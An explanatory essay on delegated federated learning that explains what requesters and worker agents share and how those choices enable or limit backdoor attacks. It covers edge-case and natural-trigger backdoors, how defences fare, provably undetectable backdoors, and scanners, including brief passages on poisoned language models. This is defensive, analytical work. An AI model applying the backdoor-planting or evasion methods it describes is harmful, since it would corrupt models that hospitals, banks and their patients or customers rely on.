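# What a requester and its worker agents share in delegated federated learning, and what each choice gives an attacker

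## The requester, the workers and the four things they may share

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in several places. A central computer sends the model to the sites that hold the data, and each site trains it on its own records and sends back only the altered model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is good training data, but much of it is private and there is a lot of it.

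In delegated federated learning, a requester wants a model and workers train all or part of it. The requester sets the requirements, assigns the work and accepts or rejects the result. Neither side sees everything the other does, so they have to agree on what to tell each other. An honest party cannot check information that the other side withholds, but disclosing it may help a dishonest party.

Suppose a hospital group wants a classifier that labels tissue scans as cancerous or clear. It has few scans of its own, and privacy law stops three outside hospitals from handing over the hundreds they have, so the group asks them to train the classifier where the scans are. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, ran something similar in Germany, with a server in Darmstadt and workers at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig.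 They used public datasets instead of the hospitals' own patient records. Their model marks out tissue types on microscope slides. On colorectal cancer slides it reached a Dice score (overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect) of 0.754, against 0.719 for a model trained on the same slides pooled in one place, though with 12 training cases the gap means little. Only six of the 68 studies covered by *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, ran across real sites.

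### One round of training

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Training means adjusting them, and federated learning does this in rounds:

1. The requester picks the workers for the round and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each worker $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, nudging the weights in whatever direction reduces the errors. It may pass over its data several times.
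3. Each worker returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, or just the change from $w_t$, which amounts to the same thing. This is the worker's update.
4. The requester averages what comes back, giving each worker influence in proportion to its data, and starts the next round from the result.

With $K$ workers taking part and $n$ examples between them, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

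Suppose two hospitals take part and the model has a single weight, now at 0.50. Hospital A trains on 300 scans and returns 0.58. Hospital B trains on 100 scans and returns 0.70. Hospital A holds three quarters of the data, so the new weight is 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.61. A real network needs this calculation for every weight, and one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues tested had 1,663,370 weights.

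Averaging two networks often doesn't produce a working network. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting weights, the average of the two performed badly, but when both started from the same weights, the average beat either one. Every worker therefore needs the current weights at the start of every round, so ordinary federated averaging gives the workers the model by design.

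### The four items

Federated averaging is only one way to divide the work. In the survey *Collaborative Machine Learning*, Wang, Pal and colleagues (2022, in print 2023) describe a wider family of methods, in which a "root agent" (the requester) seeks help from "worker agents". The root agent may split a task into submodels and give each worker a different one, such as one for each language in a multilingual document. The survey lists four things that the root agent and a worker may share for each submodel.

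| Item | What it covers | Options | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The distinctions and conditions the model must handle | Private to the worker; set by the requester; volunteered by the worker | "Must cope with faded stains and older scanners" |
| Structure | The architecture and all the weights | Private to the worker; visible to the requester; modifiable by the requester | The network itself |
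| Training data | The examples the worker learns from | Shared or not | Each hospital's scans |
| Test data | The examples on which the requester decides whether to accept | Shared or not | 1,000 labelled scans that the group holds |

A worker might keep its model's capabilities private because it owns the model and sells only its use. Otherwise, the requester specifies the capabilities it requires, or the worker discloses what its model can do. With visible structure, the worker builds and trains a model and submits it for checking. With modifiable structure, the requester can also change the model and send it back for more training, as happens in every round of federated averaging.

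Federated learning was originally meant to keep training data private, but a requester that only lacks computing power may be willing to send its data with the job. Wang and colleagues expect a requester that receives the full model to keep its test data private, since it can run the tests on its own computers. The requester can also send the tests to the worker and ask for the results. If the worker keeps the model on its own computers and the requester tests it by sending queries, the worker sees the test scans unless the two sides use cryptography to hide them, but it doesn't see the correct labels.

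Wang and colleagues count 16 sharing arrangements, from four yes-or-no choices (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). They treat visible and modifiable structure as one option. Separating the two gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 arrangements. The distinction matters because a requester can push altered weights onto the workers' machines only if it can modify the model. Splitting shared capabilities by who supplied them would bring the total to 36. Most of these combinations have no literature of their own, and nearly all the attention has gone to federated learning.

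### Accepting or rejecting the model

In all of these arrangements the requester accepts a model only if it passes a set of tests. For a trained network the rule is

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

where $F_{\Theta'}$ is the network with the weights the worker returned, $D_{valid}$ is the labelled test data, $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of those examples that the network gets right, and $a^*$ is the threshold. If the hospital group sets $a^*$ at 0.92 and tests on 1,000 scans, the model needs 920 correct answers.

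The same rule appears earlier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which gives three possible sources for $a^*$: the user's knowledge of the field, the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trains in-house, or a service agreement with the trainer. The paper also shows how a bad model can pass this check. The attacker adds a backdoor by training the network to give a wrong answer whenever an input has a chosen property, called the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal. In the paper's street-sign experiments, the trigger was a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, on a stop sign. The network recognised the sticker reliably and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images.

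A hospital could do the same with a small mark in the corner of a scan, so that the model labels every marked scan "clear". None of the group's 1,000 test scans has the mark, the model gets 940 of them right, and the group accepts it. Wang and colleagues point out that letting a worker fix a model that failed the test makes the problem worse, because the worker has learned which backdoor not to use.

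### Poisoning and levels of access

Attackers usually put backdoors into a model through poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or the updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's weights, for instance by sending a malicious update. Wang and colleagues use "data poisoning" more narrowly, to mean changing the labels on valid examples.

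Some poisoning has no trigger and makes the model worse, either overall or on one class of input. An acceptance test has a fair chance of catching this. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative learning that poisoned 10% of the training data and made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. The 99% is an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An ordinary validation set would probably expose this damage, so a backdoor with a much rarer trigger is a more serious worry for a requester.

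An attacker's options also depend on how much of the model it can see. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read the answers. With white-box access, it can see the model's full structure. A worker in federated averaging has white-box access in every round. NIST uses the term more strictly, for an attacker that also knows the training data. A hospital acting as a worker knows only its own data, so under NIST's definition it would be a "gray-box" attacker.

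### Who gains when more is shared

Wang and colleagues conclude from the four items that, in general, the job gets harder for good and bad workers alike when the requester shares less. Workers that don't know the requirements or the tests cannot tell what would satisfy the requester or which tampering would go unnoticed. They also conclude that bad workers have more freedom to cheat when workers share less. A hospital that never shows its training data can train on anything, as long as the model does reasonably well on the tests.

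In their example, the two sides share all four items. A malicious worker reads the requirements, adds training data that affect the model only in situations the requirements don't cover (the idea behind edge-case backdoors), and then runs the tests to make sure the model still passes.

Wang and colleagues argue from cases here and offer no experiment. Their point about workers seems right, but it counts only the harm that workers do. A hospital that hands over its scans becomes easier to check, but the requester can then misuse the scans. Their point about requesters looks weaker. Gu and colleagues' malicious trainer knew the architecture but never saw the validation data, and the backdoored model still passed validation because a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in any test set, secret or not. Secret tests do stop a worker from tuning a poor model to the exact questions, but they help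 much less against a backdoor triggered by something like a sticker on a stop sign.

### Three assumptions

The scheme assumes that both sides honour their agreements, so a worker that agrees to train on certain data does so. Wang and colleagues call this a "contract". They concede that what a worker shares may not be what it uses, but set the problem aside because a classification would otherwise mean little. The assumption is reasonable for sorting cases but poorly describes contractors who profit from doing less work than agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and receives a model trained for one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. Such a model could still pass rough checks. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with paid fine-tuning of language models, a delivered model and a plausible loss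 curve (the record of errors falling during training) do not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure.

The averaging formula also depends on honest reporting, since the requester may know $n_k$ only from what the worker reports. If hospital B claims 900 scans instead of 100, its share of the average rises from a quarter to three quarters and the new weight is 0.67 instead of 0.61. B can do this without changing its data or its training. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) reports that the shared model's accuracy fluctuated significantly during training in experiments where one client misreported its data count.

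Wang and colleagues also assume that a worker who runs the requester's tests reports the results truthfully. This is the most doubtful of the three assumptions, because a worker willing to plant a backdoor would probably also misreport a score. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) treats self-reported performance as unreliable and concludes that the server should evaluate each worker's model independently. That takes a lot of computation with large models and many workers, so the paper proposes that workers supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

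The remaining assumption is that the requester can always query the model through its interface. This is reasonable, because a model that nobody can query is useless. The requester therefore has at least black-box access in every arrangement. NIST lists attacks that need only this access, including membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

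### Who might attack

Wang and colleagues mostly consider a single dishonest worker, and how much harm it can do depends heavily on how many other workers there are. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider 100 clients, of which the server picks 10 at random each round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having four malicious clients in a given round. They conclude that much of the research overstates the danger of poisoning, because it assumes attackers who are numerous and always present. But their setting is phones and small devices. In the hospital example, all three workers take part in every round, so one dishonest hospital with an average amount of data controls a third of each round's result. The software may not help much either, since 11 of the 14 federated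 learning platforms that Chen and colleagues tabulate list no security guarantee against poisoning.

Workers may also collude. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) treats this as an especially severe threat because an attacker's influence grows with each client it controls. Wang and colleagues describe bad workers who take turns submitting weights so that the model never improves from round to round. They suggest that a requester might catch this by giving several workers the same submodel, provided that no more than $t$ out of $3t+1$ workers are bad. Tolerating one bad worker would then require four workers, one more than the hospital group has.

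The requester can be the attacker too. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes how a dishonest server can give some workers skewed influence, drop honest updates or alter them before averaging. A server can also try to reconstruct workers' training examples from their updates (gradient inversion). *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a server that does this by modifying the weights it sends out, relying on workers to apply them without checking. Whether to worry about a dishonest server depends on who runs it. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes that the server does not collude with workers, because large and heavily regulated organisations tend to run such servers. Its appendix drops that assumption and lets the server pool information with all but one of the workers.

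Outsiders are the easiest attackers to deal with during training, because standard encryption and authentication protect the messages between the requester and its workers. After deployment, an outsider who knows a backdoor's trigger can activate it without access to the system. Wang and colleagues imagine a driving model with a backdoor triggered by a pattern on the rear of a car. Anyone who pastes that pattern on a bumper can make the car behind misbehave.

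### Another use of "delegated"

Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), use "delegated federated learning" in a second sense, for cases where a data owner is supposed to train locally but cannot, and passes some or all of its training to a more capable machine. A wearable might hand the work to a smartphone, or a sensor to a gateway. The update still counts as the data owner's. In the hospital example, a small hospital that has the scans but no suitable hardware would rent a cloud service to train on them. The worker would then be two parties, the hospital as data owner and the cloud service as executor, and the hospital would have to ask of the cloud service much of what the hospital group asks of the hospital.

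## Sharing the requirements: backdoors in cases the requirements do not cover

Of the four items, capabilities are the hardest to share in full. The hospital group can send a network or a folder of scans as a file, but a written list of the conditions a classifier must handle always leaves something out. The group might ask for a model that handles faded stains and older scanners but not think to mention slides with a pathologist's ink marks on the glass, even though it wants the right answer on those too. A dishonest worker can put a backdoor in cases the list omits and still meet every stated requirement.

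Wang and colleagues distinguish explicit triggers, such as a sticker, which someone has to add to the input, from implicit triggers, which are kinds of input that the attacker expects the tests to lack. A backdoor like this one has an implicit trigger. If the classifier has learned to call ink-marked slides "clear", a patient can get the wrong result without anyone tampering with the slide.

### Rare inputs as triggers

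Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built backdoors with implicit triggers and called them edge-case backdoors. (Hongyi Wang led this work, and Junbo Wang led the survey.) If $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs, a set of labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_{edge}$ counts as a *p*-edge-case set when

$$P_X(x) \leq p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{edge}$$

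for some small $p > 0$. The definition puts no condition on the labels, so the attacker can choose wrong ones. The team tried this on five tasks in simulated federated learning:

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Rare inputs | Answer the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: photos of ten kinds of object | 200 | 77.68% | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| EMNIST: handwritten digits | 3,383 | 88% | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
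| ImageNet: photos in 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 69.02% | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment140: positive and negative tweets | 1,948 | 75% | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Reddit: predicting the next word | 80,000 | 18.86% | Sentences about Athens | A disparaging word, such as "terrible" |

CIFAR-10 contains photos of aeroplanes but none of Southwest planes, so the team downloaded 245 from Google Images. Because the dataset's test images also include no Southwest planes, testing a model on them cannot show that it misclassifies those planes as trucks.

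The backdoors worked with only 0.5–1% of the workers malicious. Attackers who took part less often needed more rounds, but still succeeded if training went on long enough. In all five tasks, the attack was weaker when honest workers held some of the same rare inputs with correct labels. The paper attributes this to honest training erasing the backdoor. The attack stayed fairly strong even when the attacker held half of the rare inputs and the honest workers held the other half.

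Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, ran the attack again on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, ten of them malicious. With no defence, the attack success rate was 89.76%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 88.14%, compared with 88.71% without the attack. A requester with 1,000 test images could not tell that difference from chance.

Chen and colleagues, who think the literature exaggerates the threat of poisoning, still found the edge-case attack one of the more durable. They made between 1% and 10% of the workers malicious, picked participants at random, and averaged attack success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor can work in one round and fail in the next. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, the edge-case attack was consistently effective and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, while three of the other attacks did much worse. On Purchase100, another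 table, one of the other attacks had a high success rate at one setting, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that setting, which any requester would notice.

### Natural triggers and current defences

Some recent attacks use explicit triggers that look ordinary. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), two of eight workers are malicious. One backdoor makes a hair-colour classifier output "black" for anyone in sunglasses. Another makes a traffic-sign classifier misclassify a stop sign with a small blue cap above it. The attackers also keep their updates close to the current model so that the updates don't stand out.

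The requester usually relies on robust aggregation for protection, which discards or weakens suspicious updates before averaging. The table gives attack success rates under several such defences, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Obioma and colleagues, and those in the other two columns come from *Beyond Corner Patches*.

| Defence | Rare CIFAR-10 inputs, 10% of workers malicious | Sunglasses, 25% malicious | Cap above stop sign, 25% malicious |
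|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.76% (88.14%) | 81.3% (84.5%) | 100% (97.35%) |
| Multi-Krum | 84.26% (75.91%) | 84.5% (79.5%) | 98.4% (92.45%) |
| DeepSight | 46.85% (81.92%) | – | – |
| FLAME | 13.84% (84.63%) | 59.8% (83.7%) | 99.4% (96.65%) |
| FilterFL | – | 87.8% (82.6%) | 90.0% (72.85%) |
| FLTrust | 9.74% (86.16%) | – | – |
| FeRA | 0.94% (87.63%) | – | – |

Obioma and colleagues' method, FeRA, nearly eliminates the edge-case backdoor. Like FLTrust, it needs a root set, a small clean dataset (64 examples for FeRA) that the requester keeps for judging updates.

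FLAME did well against rare inputs and failed completely against the blue cap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the cap's natural look. In the stop-sign experiment, a quarter of the workers were malicious and took part in every round. A simpler attack with the same cap also reached 98.8% under FLAME, and the comparison did not include an artificial patch. Obioma and colleagues did test a patch, and FLAME held it to 12.47%, about the same as the rare inputs. These defences operate on updates, not on the trigger itself, so a natural trigger probably helps an attacker more against the requester's tests than against its aggregation rule.

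Defences can also widen the gap in what the model covers. In one experiment in *Attack of the Tails*, ten honest workers held correctly labelled Southwest photos, but the Krum defence never selected their updates because their unusual data made the updates look suspicious. A defence could likewise exclude updates from a hospital with a rare kind of slide, although that hospital may be the only worker with the data to train the model on such slides.

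The colour of a trigger also affects how often the attack works. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, repeated the hair-colour attack with two of ten workers malicious and changed only the colour of the sunglasses. For passing black hair off as blond, white sunglasses worked 94.1% of the time and black ones 87.9%. For passing blond hair off as black, black sunglasses worked 96.6% of the time and white ones 93.0%. The same pattern held under a defence. A requirement that the model must work on people in sunglasses therefore leaves open which colours the tests should include.

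### The odds of missing a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor affects a fraction $p$ of the inputs from which the requester draws its tests. (Here $p$ is the combined share of all affected inputs, whereas the edge-case definition limits each input separately.) One random test misses the backdoor with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the backdoor affects one slide in a thousand, 1,000 tests miss it about 37% of the time and 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about $3/p$ tests, where $p$ is the fraction of slides affected, so a backdoor that affects one slide in a million would require about three million tests.

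Even these odds overstate the requester's chance of detecting the backdoor, because they count a single wrong answer as a detection. The hospital group's threshold of 0.92 allows 80 errors in 1,000 tests, and a backdoor with $p = 0.001$ causes one on average. If the model gets 940 slides right, it passes. To find the backdoor, the group would have to examine all 60 errors and realise that one of them, on an ink-marked slide, was deliberate.

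An artificial trigger makes $p$ practically zero, since no scanner produces the attacker's chosen mark. The chance of missing the backdoor is then practically 1, however many tests $n$ of the same kind the requester runs. A rare natural input can be just as safe for the attacker if the test set happens to exclude it. For example, CIFAR-10's test images include no Southwest planes, although these planes are common at American airports.

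The artificial trigger is more likely to expose the attacker once the model is in use. *Attack of the Tails* leaves $p = 0$ out of its definition because inputs wholly outside the normal distribution are easier to detect than rare ones inside it. A requester could screen incoming slides for strange marks, but it could hardly reject every slide that is merely unusual.

Random testing is much more effective once the requester knows which kind of input to test. Suppose the backdoor affects a third of ink-marked slides, and the group thinks to collect 20 of them. The probability that all 20 miss the backdoor is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%. Inspecting the model's weights is not an easy alternative, because checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard in general.

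### How much the list helps an attacker

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the malicious worker reads the requirements to find what they omit. This should help the attacker, because a requester will probably run targeted tests on the conditions it has named.

But the attackers in *Attack of the Tails* had no list and needed only to think of an airline and a film director. A worker with the model can also check its guesses by using the model's internal response to an input to estimate how unusual that input is. The Swedish digits were far less probable than ordinary ones by that measure.

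So seeing the list mainly helps an attacker avoid picking a tested case. If the requirements covered half of the rare cases a worker might think of, a blind guess would hit a tested case half the time, and seeing the list would remove that risk. If they covered one case in twenty, a blind guess would already avoid the tested cases 95% of the time. Street photographs and tweets can be odd in endless ways, so any list covers few of them. Tissue slides vary in fewer ways, so a good list could cover more of the rare cases, and seeing it would help a dishonest hospital more.

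Seeing the requirements probably gives little advantage to an attacker that can choose any rare case. It helps more if the attacker has a particular target. An attacker that wants the model to misread slides from one clinic's old scanner, for example, needs to know whether the group has asked for data from old scanners. None of these experiments compares attackers who have the requirements with attackers who don't, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

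### What honest workers lose without it

Withholding the requirements has a more predictable drawback. Suppose 100 of the group's 1,000 test slides come from older scanners, and an honest hospital doesn't know this, so it trains on its recent slides. Its model gets 855 of the other 900 right but only 60 of the 100 old ones. The total is 915, five fewer than the group requires, so the group rejects the model. If the hospital had known, it could have added slides from its archive. If the model then got 85 of the old ones right, the total would be 940.

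Sharing the requirements can also help the defence. An honest worker that knows the group cares about ink marks can supply correctly labelled slides with ink marks, and the attack weakened in all five tasks when honest workers held the rare inputs. A defence like Krum could remove that benefit by rejecting those workers' updates. On balance, the group is better off sharing its requirements and keeping its test slides private, though workers may still learn something about those slides from the scores it reports.

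Sometimes a worker volunteers information about what its model can do. A hospital might disclose that it trained on slides from adult patients and two models of scanner. The group can then check those claims and run extra tests on children's slides and slides from other scanners. Anyone else who sees the disclosure also learns where the model is weak. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evasion attacks, in which an attacker gives a model inputs with features it cannot recognise. If the model's limitations are published, the attacker does not have to search for those features.

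The survey adds that an attacker can create such a weakness by withholding training data. A hospital that leaves out every faded slide has not poisoned any data, and an auditor would find no false labels in its training set. If the hospital has also declared that the model is unreliable on faded slides, it can use that declaration as an excuse when the model fails on them.

### Requirements written by software agents

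*Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which a data owner says in plain language what a model should do. An AI agent turns the request into a training task, looks for other data owners and negotiates terms with their agents. Every participant works from a signed manifest that fixes the model package, the configuration and the training parameters. The requester therefore shares its stated requirements with all the workers.

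In the demonstration, four Macs trained a classifier for cats, dogs, birds, ships and trucks. The requester had pictures only of cats and dogs, and the other three machines held the remaining classes. To find suitable workers, the requester had to tell them what it wanted.

Each owner in the system trusts the host software on its own machine, the window where it approves actions, and the store that holds its credentials, but not messages and files from other participants or anything its own agent reads. The system's guarantees cover the owner's authorisation of each action, file integrity and payment accounting. When an agent in the demonstration altered the model package before delivery, the receiving machine rejected the package.

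These guarantees do not cover how the trained model behaves on inputs that nobody listed. After each round, some participants act as voters. They check that the new weights have the right format and plausible values, then compare the new model with the previous one on their own validation data and approve it if its loss (a measure of error) is lower. Voters with varied data cover more cases than a single requester would. But a backdoor on inputs that no voter holds need not raise any voter's loss, so voters could approve an update that contained one if it also improved the model on ordinary pictures. The five classes in the demonstration do not include aeroplanes, so a model that labelled every Southwest plane a truck would still satisfy the request.

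## Handing back the finished model: what a requester can detect by inspecting it

A requester that receives the whole model can test it, and can also read every weight, compare it with other models and continue training it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how much this access helps against a dishonest worker.

In one example, a bank (the requester) hires a company (the worker) to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The company hands over the classifier's full structure, and the bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept to itself.

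A dishonest company hired to train a bank's loan-approval model could plant a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the amount. It could then charge applicants for telling them which digits to enter. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some kinds of model the bank has no practical way to tell whether the backdoor is there.

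### What "undetectable" means

Suppose honest training produces a classifier $h$ and dishonest training produces $\tilde h$. Both answer 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The dishonest worker also keeps a secret key, which lets it take any input $x$ and quickly compute a nearby input $x'$ that reverses the answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The bank inspects the classifier with some algorithm $D$, which outputs 1 if it judges that the classifier has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$, the gap

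$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. An algorithm that flags honest and backdoored classifiers equally often has a gap of 0 and tells the bank nothing.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the gap is negligible when $D$ has only black-box access, and white-box undetectable if the gap is negligible even with white-box access. (Here the access is the inspector's, not the attacker's.) The 2022 paper has three main results:

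| Inspector's access | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature networks: one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and a trained output layer | Lattice problems are hard: nobody can quickly find short vectors in a grid with many dimensions |
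| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units (which turn negative values into zero) | Sparse PCA is hard: nobody can quickly spot a faint pattern in a few variables among many noisy ones |

The black-box result applies to every classifier but does little to protect a worker once the bank has the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), white-box inspection easily finds this kind of backdoor, and the bank can then refuse the model. The bank still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that finding one without the key is infeasible even with the weights.

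The white-box results are more worrying for the bank, although they cover only simple networks. The worker can leave the bank's data and the agreed training algorithm unchanged, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. A certificate that the training ran as agreed would not reveal this tampering unless it also covered the random numbers. One remedy in the paper is for the bank to supply the random numbers itself.

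The white-box backdoors also have a weakness. Anyone who has seen one altered input can work out how to alter others, so the company's paying customers could soon stop needing the company. In the cosine networks, the bank's classifier would be fragile, but the key would give the company no special power over it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to get a wrong answer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

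### Why secret tests and further training do not help

The black-box theorem applies to every efficient way of choosing queries. Drawing 1,000 applications at random and keeping them secret is one such way, so the worker can hide a backdoor without knowing which applications were drawn. The white-box theorems lead to the same conclusion. If the backdoored classifier did noticeably worse on the bank's tests, the tests would be an efficient way to tell it from an honest one, which the theorems rule out. In the missed-test calculation for requirements, the affected share of ordinary inputs is practically zero.

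The bank also can't rule out a backdoor by testing for robustness, that is, by checking whether small changes to an application flip the decision. If someone invented a training method that guarantees robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a classifier that looks just as robust, although every input has a close neighbour with the opposite answer. For the cosine networks, the backdoor needs a change of size about $d^{\varepsilon}$ to an input with $d$ features, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. Natural adversarial examples need a change of about $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the sizes are 10 and 100, ignoring constants.

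A requester could also train the delivered model for a few more rounds to try to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a worker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent. Their black-box backdoors can therefore survive any amount of retraining. But a bank that retrained such a network would see that it hadn't changed, which ought to make the bank suspicious. The paper left open whether the white-box backdoors can also survive retraining.

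### Backdoors that unlimited computing power would miss

All these results assume an inspector with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that limit for a class of deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by a random Gaussian matrix with only $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
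- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest gap that any test can achieve between the two, however long it runs. If the distance is 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. The bound is nearly tight, since the paper also describes an efficient test that achieves a gap of about this size.

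Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one has a key that lets the worker take any input and find a different one that gets almost the same output, which could produce false matches in a system that compares images. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by how much closer the worker can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can. The strength is at least about $2^{n/m}/(\sqrt{nm}\,\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the distortion of the later layers (the ratio of their largest stretch to their smallest).

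The guarantee requires far more inputs than the paper's own demonstration had. The team trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes, with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. A simple classifier using the network's output got about 89% of the test pictures right. But at this size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, which is far too large to rule out a successful test. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same $m$ would take 2.56 million inputs per picture. The strength formula also gives less than 1 at the demonstration's size, so it does not guarantee the worker any advantage.

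The demonstration used a stronger backdoor than the theorem provides, and the statistical guarantee no longer holds at that strength. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the key brought two outputs within $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ of each other, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.13. The weights passed a standard check for normality. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests may well fail to detect the backdoor at this strength too, but haven't proved it.

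The lattice assumption has a different role in the two papers. For the 2022 cosine networks, the proof that the bank can't find the backdoor depends on it, so a fast lattice algorithm would invalidate that proof. In the 2026 networks, the backdoor stays hidden even if the assumption is false, and the assumption is needed only to show that outsiders can't match the worker's power. It is still a conjecture, although cryptographers have examined it closely because new encryption standards depend on it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) still treats the theorems based on lattices and sparse PCA as limits on what an auditor can do.

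### Networks trained in the usual way

Most networks violate at least the first two of the three constraints. Ordinary training changes the first layer. A classifier also has to narrow to a few outputs, and a narrowing layer maps some different inputs to the same output, which the second constraint forbids. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues built a network that turns pictures of garments into lists of numbers instead of one that names the garment. The bank's classifier, which outputs a single yes or no, would not meet the constraints.

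*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary practice by starting from trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. It proves white-box undetectability if sparse PCA is hard. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture.

But their theorem compares the backdoored model with a copy of the honest model with random noise added to the weights, not with the honest model. They argue that a fair inspector shouldn't reject the noisy copy, because it produces the same outputs as the original. That seems right for a public model library, which would otherwise reject harmless models. But a bank that paid for a model could reasonably ask why the weights contain noise. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a model with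 one of the larger drops might fail the bank's acceptance test.

A worker that can only poison training labels is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it. A defender can therefore reconstruct any such backdoor if it has the weights and as many labelled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. The bank can't count on this result, because it has no such examples before anyone has used the backdoor, and because a company that delivers a finished model can set the weights directly.

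No one yet knows whether a worker can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary deep network without noise or a frozen random layer. These theorems also don't cover workers in federated averaging, who have less freedom than the bank's contractor because the requester chooses the starting weights and averages each worker's update with the rest.

### What scanners find

In practice many backdoors are easy to find. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a scanner that uses only the final layer's weights and takes about a millisecond per model. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. Even this false-positive rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a requester scanning 10,000 models would flag about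 97 backdoored models and 94 clean ones.

Language models are harder to check because a trigger can be almost any phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in twenty.

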